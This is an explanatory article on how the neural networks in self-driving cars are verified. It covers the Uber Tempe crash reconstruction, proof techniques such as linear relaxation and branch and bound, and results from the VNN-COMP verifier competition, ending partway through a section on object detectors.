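# Verifying the neural networks that detect obstacles, predict their paths and avoid collisions in self-driving cars

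## What do a self-driving car's networks do, and what does it mean to verify them?

A self-driving car's computer steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. It takes readings from cameras, and usually also from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light), and turns them into a path for the car many times a second. Neural networks now do much of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which engineers set by training the network on recorded examples. Because engineers don't write the network's rules themselves, they can't check them line by line as they could with an ordinary program.

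In computer science, verification means proving that a system has a precisely stated property. For the neural networks in a self-driving car, the term covers both formal and statistical methods. Formal methods produce mathematical proofs about a network or the motion of the whole car. Statistical methods use samples to compute guarantees that hold with a chosen probability. Each result applies to a particular component under particular conditions.

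### One pedestrian, four stages

Suppose a car is driving along a street at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and a pedestrian is standing 20 m ahead and 1.5 m to the side of the car's path, the strip of road its body will pass over. If the brakes come on 0.5 s after the sensors register a reason to brake, the car rolls 5 m in that time. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. That leaves 5 m to spare, which is half a second of driving at 10 m/s. An adult walking at 1.4 m/s would step into the path after about 1.1 s, and the car would reach her after 2 s if it didn't brake. If the software recognises one second too late that she is crossing, the car hits her at about 7 m/s.

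The traditional design has four modules. The *detector* takes the current sensor readings and outputs a list of road users, each with a type, position, size and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. For this scene, the list might contain one entry, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, 20.1 m ahead and 1.6 m to the right of the path, with confidence 0.9.

The *tracker* receives these lists one after another and matches their entries, so that a pedestrian who appears in two lists counts as one person. It outputs each road user's past positions, speed and heading. A longer history allows a more accurate speed estimate. If each position can be wrong by 0.1 m, a speed calculated from two positions taken 0.1 s apart can be wrong by 2 m/s, which is more than the pedestrian's walking speed. If the positions are taken 1 s apart, the error is at most 0.2 m/s.

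The *trajectory predictor* receives the histories, often with a map, and outputs where each road user will probably be over the next few seconds. A person at the kerb may wait or cross, so most predictors output several possible paths for the same person, each with a probability, which is called *multimodal prediction*. Here the predictor might give 0.7 to waiting and 0.3 to crossing. The *planner* combines the predicted paths with the map, the route and the car's speed, and outputs a trajectory for the car, which a controller converts into steering and braking. With half a second to spare, the planner cannot wait until it is clear whether the pedestrian will cross, so it has to slow the car even though the pedestrian will probably wait.

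Researchers grade predictors mainly by two numbers. *Average displacement error* (ADE) is the distance between predicted and true position, averaged over all the time steps of the prediction: ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖, where p̂ₜ is the predicted and pₜ the true position at step t, and T is the number of steps. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is that distance at the last step. Suppose the pedestrian does cross at 1.4 m/s, and the predictor has her standing still. At steps of half a second the errors are 0.7, 1.4, 2.1 and 2.8 m, so the ADE is 1.75 m and the FDE 2.8 m. The errors would be the same if the predictor had her crossing at the right speed but also drifting up the road, away from the car, at 1.4 m/s. Yet the planner would brake for this second prediction and drive on with the first, which leaves the car's path free.

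Researchers usually score a multimodal predictor only on whichever of its alternative paths came closest to the truth, which adds another gap between score and safety. A predictor that lists the crossing as one path among six, with a probability of 1%, gets a perfect mark, although a planner that discards unlikely paths would never brake. Grading the planner's own output by its distance from the path a human driver took in a recording has a similar problem. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), this distance often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the system's own mistakes.

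### How an error travelled through the stages in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had computed in the seconds before the crash.

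The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away and travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s), and the system tracked her until the crash. The problem was how the later stages interpreted the detection. Uber's software assigned each object a class, and each class had a typical goal. For example, a vehicle in a lane was expected to continue along that lane. The software used the goal and the object's tracking history to predict its path, but whenever the class changed, it discarded the history and treated the object as new. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal and assumed that they would stay where they were.

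So the software kept restarting its prediction of the woman's path from nothing. It first classified her as a vehicle from radar, then 0.4 s later as "other" and static from lidar. At 4.2 s before impact it classified her as a vehicle again, and once that class had persisted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car's. Between 3.8 and 2.7 s the class changed several times between vehicle and "other", and the prediction changed with it. At 2.6 s the software classified her as a static bicycle, and at 2.5 s as a bicycle moving along the neighbouring lane. None of these predicted paths crossed the car's. The software did not place her fully in the car's lane until 1.2 s before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

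The car still had time to stop when it changed her class to bicycle, 2.6 s before impact and a little under 50 m away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing by at most 5 m/s³, and simple arithmetic gives a stopping distance of about 42 m at that speed under those limits. By 1.2 s before impact the car could no longer stop in time, and it hit her at 39 mph. The last stage had made matters worse. To keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, Uber had programmed the car to withhold hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, and afterwards to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether.

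The software was not the only cause of the crash. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variants of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

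The crash is instructive for verification because the NTSB found no sensor or system failure in the recorded data. The detector would have passed a test that checked only whether it reported an object where the woman was. The modules behaved as Uber had designed them, but the predictor relied on an object's class staying the same, and the detector's classification of the woman changed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began to brake more than 4 s before the original moment of impact.

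### End-to-end networks

Such interfaces are one reason developers have moved away from separate modules. Guan and colleagues call these interfaces brittle because a team may tune its detector for a score that has little to do with planning, or its predictor for forecasts that the planner cannot use. The alternative, called *end-to-end* driving, is to train the whole chain together on the final driving task.

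The term "end-to-end" covers different kinds of driving system. In the narrow sense, it means a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building networks that go from raw sensor data to steering. But many systems called end-to-end keep intermediate stages. UniAD, an influential research system, still performs detection, tracking and prediction, all trained to serve the planner. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. In end-to-end training, error signals from the final output run back through every part of the network, but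 the parts can remain distinct.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar readings into a list of objects. A second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Waymo trains the whole system end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements within it, partly so that it can check them while the car drives.

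This choice determines what engineers can verify. If a network still outputs a list of objects, an engineer can check whether it includes a pedestrian who is on the street. If it outputs only steering or a trajectory, the pedestrian's position appears nowhere in readable form, and the engineer can check only the car's behaviour. Size also limits verification, because networks with billions of parameters are beyond formal proof in most realistic cases, as Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, which the company reduces to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry conference.

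Companies such as Nvidia and Waymo check the networks' outputs. Nvidia's design includes a layer that compares the trajectory from a conventional set of modules with the one from the large model and selects between them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based, so it needs to be verified too.

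How much the retained structure improves safety is disputed. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Axios observed that the standards Waymo advocates favour its own head start, and that its experience does not settle the matter. The structure has not prevented all failures either. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from freeways after they had strayed into construction zones (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

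### Testing, proof and specification

Testing means running the system on some inputs and checking the results. "People carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience," Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. However long they test, they try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that could occur. A colour image of a million pixels consists of three million values, each typically a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the number of possible images has more than 1.4 million digits, though a person would see the same picture in all of them. A proof can cover all of these images at once.

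A proof needs a *specification*, which is a precise statement of the property to be proved. For a car, it must describe the system and the conditions in which it operates, and set a requirement on the outcome. Mitra and colleagues use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera. The property is that the aircraft is never more than a distance d from the centre line, where d comes from the width of the taxiway. For the pedestrian scene, the specification might be that, for every start in which the car goes at most 10 m/s and the pedestrian is at least 20 m ahead and walks at most 2 m/s, the moving car never touches her.

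Properties of this form contain words like "always", "never" and "until", which have exact mathematical meanings in *temporal logics*. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers have written rules from the German traffic code in such logics, including the rule on safe following distance. Some of these logics can also be used to measure by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule, which helps where the law asks only for a "sufficient" distance. Rules can conflict, for example when a car has to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, so some specifications rank the rules and allow the car to break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one.

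A *verifier* is a program that tries to determine whether a system satisfies a specification. It is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property as true or false. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5, and its confidence ranges from 0.62 to 0.70 over all the slightly altered versions of one image. The detector then reports the pedestrian in every version, which is the property to be verified. A verifier that only estimates an outer bound on the range might compute 0.45 to 0.80. Because part of that range lies below 0.5, the verifier must answer "unknown". It is sound, because the true range always lies inside the computed one, but it is incomplete, because it can't settle this property. A program that tests a million altered images and declares the detector safe if it finds the pedestrian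 in all of them is unsound, because the detector might miss the pedestrian in an image that wasn't tested.

Verification can be both sound and complete for small systems. But exact verification is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the system. Methods for larger systems therefore use rough enclosures and are not complete, as Manas and colleagues note. A safety argument always needs a sound verifier, but even a sound verifier proves its theorem only about the description of the car and the street that it is given.

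### Why "detect every pedestrian" is not yet a specification

The most natural requirement for a detector, that it detect every pedestrian, is the hardest to write down formally. A proof about a network covers a set of possible inputs, and a camera-based detector's inputs are arrays of pixel values. The requirement would have to say that for every array that shows a pedestrian, the output contains a matching entry. But no one has a formula that identifies those arrays. Such a formula would itself be a perfect detector, making the network unnecessary.

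The phrase also leaves open questions that an exact version would have to settle. With a typical camera, whose focal length equals 1,000 pixel widths, a person 1.7 m tall is 85 pixels high at 20 m but fewer than nine at 200 m, so an exact version needs a cut-off. It must also specify whether the detector has to report a man whose legs show beneath a parked van, a figure on an advertising poster, or a woman pushing a bicycle. And the phrase sets no limit on false alarms, so a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere would satisfy it while making the car undrivable. Uber's car withheld its brakes to guard against false alarms.

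Mitra and colleagues suggest requiring that the estimated distance between the car and the centre of its lane be close to the true distance, so that |s − s_est|² ≤ r, where s is the true value, s_est the network's estimate and r the permitted error. They argue that this requirement is easy to state, whereas defining lane markings by the colours of pixels is unrealistic. They extend the idea to the distance of pedestrians. In the running example, we can calculate the tolerable error. The car needs 15 m to stop, so a planner that brakes once the estimated distance has fallen to 17 m stops in time if the estimate is never more than 2 m too long. If it can be 5 m too long, the planner has to brake at an estimated 20 m.

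A proof about the network alone cannot establish a bound on the error in its distance estimates, because the pixels do not contain the true distance. Engineers have to compare the estimates with measured distances, in simulation or on instrumented roads. A proof about the rest of the car can then take the bound as an assumption, called a *perception contract*.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Nobody can prove the property that everyone wants, so researchers prove properties close to it. The table illustrates each one with the pedestrian scene, using invented figures.

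| Guarantee | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An output is stable under small input changes (*local robustness*) | The detector still reports her if every colour value in this image shifts by up to one step | This one image, and this size and type of change |
| A margin contains the truth with a given probability (*coverage*) | With probability 95%, her position in 2 s lies within 0.8 m of the predicted one | Past scenes that resemble the new one statistically |
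| A control loop never reaches a collision state | From any start at 20 m or more, the moving car never touches her | Correct limits on her motion, the car's motion and the perception error |
| A failure rate lies below a bound | With 95% confidence, the car fails to brake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 such encounters | Test encounters that represent the real ones |

A locally robust detector can still be wrong. If it misses a pedestrian in the original image, a proof of local robustness shows that it also misses her in every nearby image. Coverage is an average over many scenes, so it does not guarantee that the margin holds for any particular pedestrian. At ten predictions a second, a margin with 95% coverage can fail about 1,800 times in an hour of driving.

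Of the four guarantees, only the one about the control loop covers collisions directly, and it depends most on its assumptions. For example, Uber could have proved in 2018 that its car never hits an object whose path it predicts correctly, and the woman in Tempe would still have died, because the car predicted her path incorrectly. A bound on the failure rate doesn't require a model of how the car works, which makes it the natural choice for an end-to-end network, but it applies only to the software version and mix of streets that were tested.

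## How can a property of a neural network be proved, and for how large a network?

A neural network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through an *activation function*. The one that verification researchers have studied most is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). When z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z, and when z is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0.

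This switch makes a ReLU network hard to analyse. If we knew which units were on, we could delete the others, and the output would be a weighted sum of the inputs. We could then find the largest output that the permitted inputs can produce by solving a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. But different inputs switch on different units. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Most of these patterns never occur, but we can't tell in advance which ones.

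Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For any such formula, one can build a ReLU network whose outputs reach certain values exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers build are often much easier to verify.

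### Bounding a small network

Suppose a network receives two measurements of a pedestrian's position along the kerb, x1 and x2, taken a moment apart and both between 0.9 and 1.1 m. The network has two ReLU units, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is y = h1 + h2. At least one unit is always 0, so y is the distance moved. The property to prove is that y stays below 0.3 m. It is true because the two measurements differ by at most 0.2 m.

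*Interval propagation* is the way to look for a proof that needs the least computation. It computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, from the ranges in the layer before. The difference x1 − x2 lies between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2, and so does h2. This gives an upper bound of 0.4 on their sum, which is above 0.3, so the attempt fails. The bound is sound but loose, because it allows h1 and h2 both to be 0.2, as if the pedestrian had moved 0.2 m forwards and 0.2 m backwards at once. Interval propagation keeps only one range per unit and ignores the fact that both units depend on the same difference. In a deep network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

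*Linear relaxation* keeps the dependence. Write d for x1 − x2. Between d = −0.2 and d = 0.2, the graph of ReLU(d) is a bent line that stays at 0 until d = 0 and then climbs to 0.2. The straight line that joins its two end points, 0.5d + 0.1, never lies below it. In general, if a unit's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and from below ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at least z. These three lines enclose the bent graph in a triangle. In the example, h1 ≤ 0.5d + 0.1. The input of h2 is −d, so h2 ≤ −0.5d + 0.1. Adding the two gives y ≤ 0.2, because the terms in d cancel, and the property is proved.

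The triangle is needed only for unstable units, whose sum can be either positive or negative depending on the input. A stable unit is on for all permitted inputs or off for all of them, so it is already linear and can be represented exactly. The number of unstable units depends on how much the input may vary, so a network that is easy to verify for tiny input changes can be infeasible to verify for larger ones.

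The linear relaxation matched the true maximum here, but often it doesn't. Suppose we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.1), and a second output, w = h1 − 2h3, and have to prove that w stays below 0.12. As d grows from 0, w rises to 0.1 at d = 0.1 and then falls back to 0, so the property holds. But intervals give an upper bound of 0.2, and the linear relaxation gives 0.15, because it allows h1 to be 0.15 at d = 0.1, where h3 can be 0. Both bounds are above 0.12, so neither method proves the property.

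*Branch and bound* splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If d is negative, h1 is off and w is at most 0. If d is 0 or more, h1 is on and equals d. Since h3 is at least 0 and at least d − 0.1, w is at most d − 2 × max(0, d − 0.1), which never exceeds 0.1. Every input falls under one of the two cases, and both bounds are below 0.12, so the proof is complete. For the original output y, the same split on the sign of x1 − x2 gives a bound of 0.2 even with plain intervals, because one of the two units is off in each case.

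A verifier repeats this procedure automatically. When a case's bound isn't good enough, it searches for a real counterexample, usually by changing the input in small steps that bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds one, the property is false. If not, it splits the case again on another unstable unit. Once it has split on every unstable unit, each remaining case is a linear programme, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. But the number of cases can double with every round of splits, so the verifier may run out of time before it finishes.

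A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the example, halving the ranges of x1 and x2 produces four boxes, and intervals give a bound of 0.2 in each. Splitting the inputs works well for networks with only a few of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers of image networks usually split on the units instead.

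### Exact solvers

Before branch and bound became the dominant approach, researchers tried to use existing solvers built for other purposes. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To verify the pedestrian network with one, we ask it to find values of x1 and x2, within their ranges, that violate the property by making y at least 0.3. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

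*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a network, apart from its activation functions, translates into linear conditions that must all hold at once, and these are easy to handle. But each ReLU adds an either/or condition, and a general-purpose solver works through the combinations. According to Katz and colleagues, the earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

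Their own algorithm, Reluplex, postpones the either/or decisions as long as possible. It gives each unit two variables, its input sum b and its output f, and temporarily allows f to differ from ReLU(b). In the example, it might start with x1 = x2 = 1, which makes b1 and b2 both 0, and set f1 to 0.3 and f2 to 0. All the linear conditions now hold, but f1 should be ReLU(0) = 0. Raising b1 to 0.3 would fix this, but x1 − x2 can't exceed 0.2. Lowering f1 to 0 would force f2 up to 0.3, causing the same problem in the second unit. After repeated failures, Reluplex splits on a unit. If the first unit is on, f1 is at most 0.2 and the second unit is off. If the first unit is off, f1 is 0 and f2 is at most 0.2. The total is below 0.3 in both cases, so there is no counterexample. Katz and colleagues found in their experiments that many units never needed a split, which shrank the search by a factor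 of ten or more.

Mixed-integer solvers, which companies use for tasks such as scheduling, accept the same problem in a different form. Each unstable unit gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, together with the conditions

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These conditions make h equal z when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle of the linear relaxation. A mixed-integer solver starts with this relaxed version and then branches on the variables that came out fractional, so it too performs a kind of branch and bound. It has the same worst-case weakness, as Katz and colleagues observed. The bounds l and u matter a great deal, because a narrower range between them makes the triangle thinner and leaves less to search.

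### ACAS Xu

The first networks of practical interest that researchers verified exactly came from aviation. Katz and colleagues verified networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, which is either "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft stay on course, or one of four turns.

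Because the inputs are physical quantities, the researchers could write down what the networks should do more easily than they could for a requirement like "detect every pedestrian". One property is that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Another is that it never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Each property covers a whole region of situations, whereas local robustness concerns only the neighbourhood of a single input.

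Researchers now check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three years later, *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared several verifiers on a desktop computer. To check one property on all 45 networks, Reluplex took 28,454 s, or nearly eight hours. An exact method that pushes sets of possible values through the network took 1,371 s, and another verifier, ReluVal, took 416 s. All three proved the property for 42 networks and found that the other three violate it. Approximate methods were faster but proved the property for fewer networks. One took 3 s and proved it for two networks, and a more precise one took 52 s and proved it for 29.

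By 2026 three verifiers could settle all 186 problems within a limit of 116 s per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. One verifier, PyRAT, needed between 1.1 and 2.8 s for each of the first 45 problems. Part of the speedup over the early tools comes from graphics processors, which those tools didn't use. Proving a property of the network's advice does not by itself show whether the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on how the aircraft moves in response.

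### The verification competition

The figures for 2026 come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. Research groups and companies submit problems, called instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits for one set of instances can normally total no more than six hours. The organisers run every verifier on rented servers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

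*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the competition and one withdrew. The main track had 16 sets of instances, and an extended track had nine more. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It can bound a unit from below with any line αz where α is between 0 and 1, and it adjusts these slopes automatically to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to further adjustable numbers that carry the effect of each split into the bounds of the other units. The method runs on a graphics processor, which can handle many cases in parallel. For small networks, it can also use a mixed-integer solver.

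The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools from 11 teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 3,373 instances in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also settled all 245 instances in the extended track. Vibecheck came second in the main track with 3,108. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

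The following table shows how the winner did in 2026 on networks of different kinds and sizes. Most of the image problems concern local robustness.

| Network | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per instance | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 |
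| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Collins Aerospace image network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour on average | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 |

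The share of instances that a tool settles depends heavily on who picked them, so the 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed on a network chosen at random. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the organisers of the problem set first removed every image that a simple relaxation could verify. For the transformers, they also removed images for which they could find a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team itself supplied seven of the 24 sets in the main track, one of them a cut-down object detector.

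A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple helps show how much the splitting contributes. It looks for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation, and stops if that fails. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, while the tools that split proved 139. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so linear relaxation was almost always enough there.

### Wrong answers

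Verifiers can have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had the most, 955, which its developer attributes largely to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. These counts include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs, but only false proofs are dangerous for a safety argument.

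False proofs are also harder to catch. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists can't be checked this way. The organisers notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they know the answer in advance. Some problem sets are designed to expose false proofs. One consists of logic puzzles with known solutions, converted into networks. Another contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods.

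On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. But almost none of the instances have a known counterexample, so a tool that declared everything safe would have got the same score as ACT. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, so its 200 claimed proofs deserve caution until someone confirms them independently. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal that verifiers should output proofs that a separate program can check.

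### How far this is from a driving network

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The reduced version of Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super that runs in a car has nearly 15 times as many. Separate detectors are much smaller, often with tens of millions of parameters, but their size alone does not show that they can already be verified.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a property can be proved, however. The 18 properties for VGG16 include changes to a single pixel and changes to all pixels. When a change is small enough, most of a network's units are stable, so a larger network takes longer to compute but adds few cases to check. The traffic sign classifiers are about a hundred times smaller, yet no tool proved any property of them. Their designers restricted most weights and activations to +1 or −1 to save computing power, and tested colour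 changes of 1 to 15 steps out of 255. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, so the property was false in those cases.

The Relusplitter problem set directly tests how unstable units affect verification. Its software rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the network harder to verify. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT, which had settled all of ACAS Xu, settled only 94.

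The number of inputs matters too. A camera image of a million pixels has about 20 times as many input values as VGG16 takes. The closest network in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million inputs, and all six of its instances ended in counterexamples. Large networks with very few inputs can be easier to verify. One set contains networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which generate a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 instances, eight of them with a proof. Such a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, which may not resemble what a real camera records.

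Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, the best of them classified 85% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 60%. For changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy dropped to 58% and the certified share to 35%. Even for these networks, the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 s per image on up to 14% of the images. At ten images a second, each camera on a car would produce 36,000 an hour, so for the foreseeable future engineers can verify selected images before release but not every image as it arrives.

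### Transformers

Many recent driving models are transformers, the architecture also used in large language models. They are harder to verify than other networks of similar size because of their central operation, *attention*, which calculates how relevant each part of the input is to every other part and then averages the parts, weighted by relevance. An ordinary layer multiplies values that depend on the input by fixed weights. In attention the weights also depend on the input, so the network multiplies one uncertain quantity by another.

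This breaks the method in two ways. First, the relaxation of a product is much looser than the triangle for a ReLU. If p and q each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 at p = q = 0, where the product is exactly 0. Second, products are curved everywhere, and so is softmax, the function that turns relevance scores into weights. No finite number of on/off cases makes the network linear, so the argument for completeness fails. A verifier can still split the range of a quantity into smaller and smaller pieces, but it isn't guaranteed to finish.

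Work on verifying vision transformers is at an early stage. The two in the competition have two or three layers, three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and at most 76,000 parameters. The version of Alpamayo that runs in a car has more than 25,000 times as many. The designers of the two networks also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler alternative because the networks would otherwise have been too difficult to verify. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to be proved is that the answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255. With easy images excluded, the best undisputed result is 123 proofs out of 200.

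### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounded ones

Most of these proofs assume that a network computes exactly, with real numbers. The computer in a car uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits (about 7 in the common 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format), and it rounds the result of each operation. In the pedestrian example, the largest possible output is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, but a standard 64-bit calculation gives 0.20000000000000007. The program can therefore exceed 0.2 even though y has been proved never to do so in the mathematical network.

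This error is harmless, since the requirement was to stay below 0.3. But in a network with millions of operations the errors can add up, and they depend on the machine. Floating-point addition can give slightly different results when the order of the terms changes, and a graphics processor may add terms in a different order from a CPU. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another.

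The organisers scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting a counterexample if its output came within one millionth of a violation. The more lenient rule made more tools look unsound. NNV went from no wrong answers to 19, and CORA from 2 to 20, though many of the answers newly marked wrong may have been correct for the exact property. In 2026 the organisers went back to a strict test for any counterexample that could invalidate another tool's proof, and they specified the software and processor for running it. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right when an output lies extremely close to the limit.

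There are two ways to deal with rounding error. The simpler one is to prove a stronger property than necessary, for example that y stays below 0.29 when the requirement is 0.3, provided that somebody has bounded the total rounding error. The other is to use a verifier that includes rounding in its own calculations. PyRAT's developers say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Rounding errors are small compared with the changes that engineers often make on purpose. To run a network on a car's limited hardware, they may store its weights with 8 bits instead of 32, or train a smaller network to imitate it. The result is a different function from the one in the proof, so they have to verify the version that the car will run.

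## What has been proved about networks that detect obstacles?

Many of the networks in the verification competition are image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. A detector has to label each road user in the image and give its position. This makes the requirement harder to state, and the usual verifiers need extra steps to prove that a detector meets it.

### What a detector outputs

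For each road user, a camera-based detector outputs a class such as "pedestrian", a confidence score and a *bounding box*, an upright rectangle that should enclose the road user as tightly as possible. Four numbers define the box, for example the pixel positions of its left, right, top and bottom edges.

Researchers usually judge a detector's box by its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the true box. This is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 if the boxes are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The pedestrian 20 m ahead of the car is about 85 pixels tall and 30 wide, so her true box covers 2,550 pixels. If the detector's box has the right size but lies 5 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 25 × 85 = 2,125 pixels and together cover 2,550 + 2,550 − 2,125 = 2,975, so the IoU is about 0.71. A common rule counts a box as correct if its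 IoU is at least 0.5. Like the displacement errors of a trajectory predictor, the IoU is the same for an error towards the car's path as for an equal error away from it.

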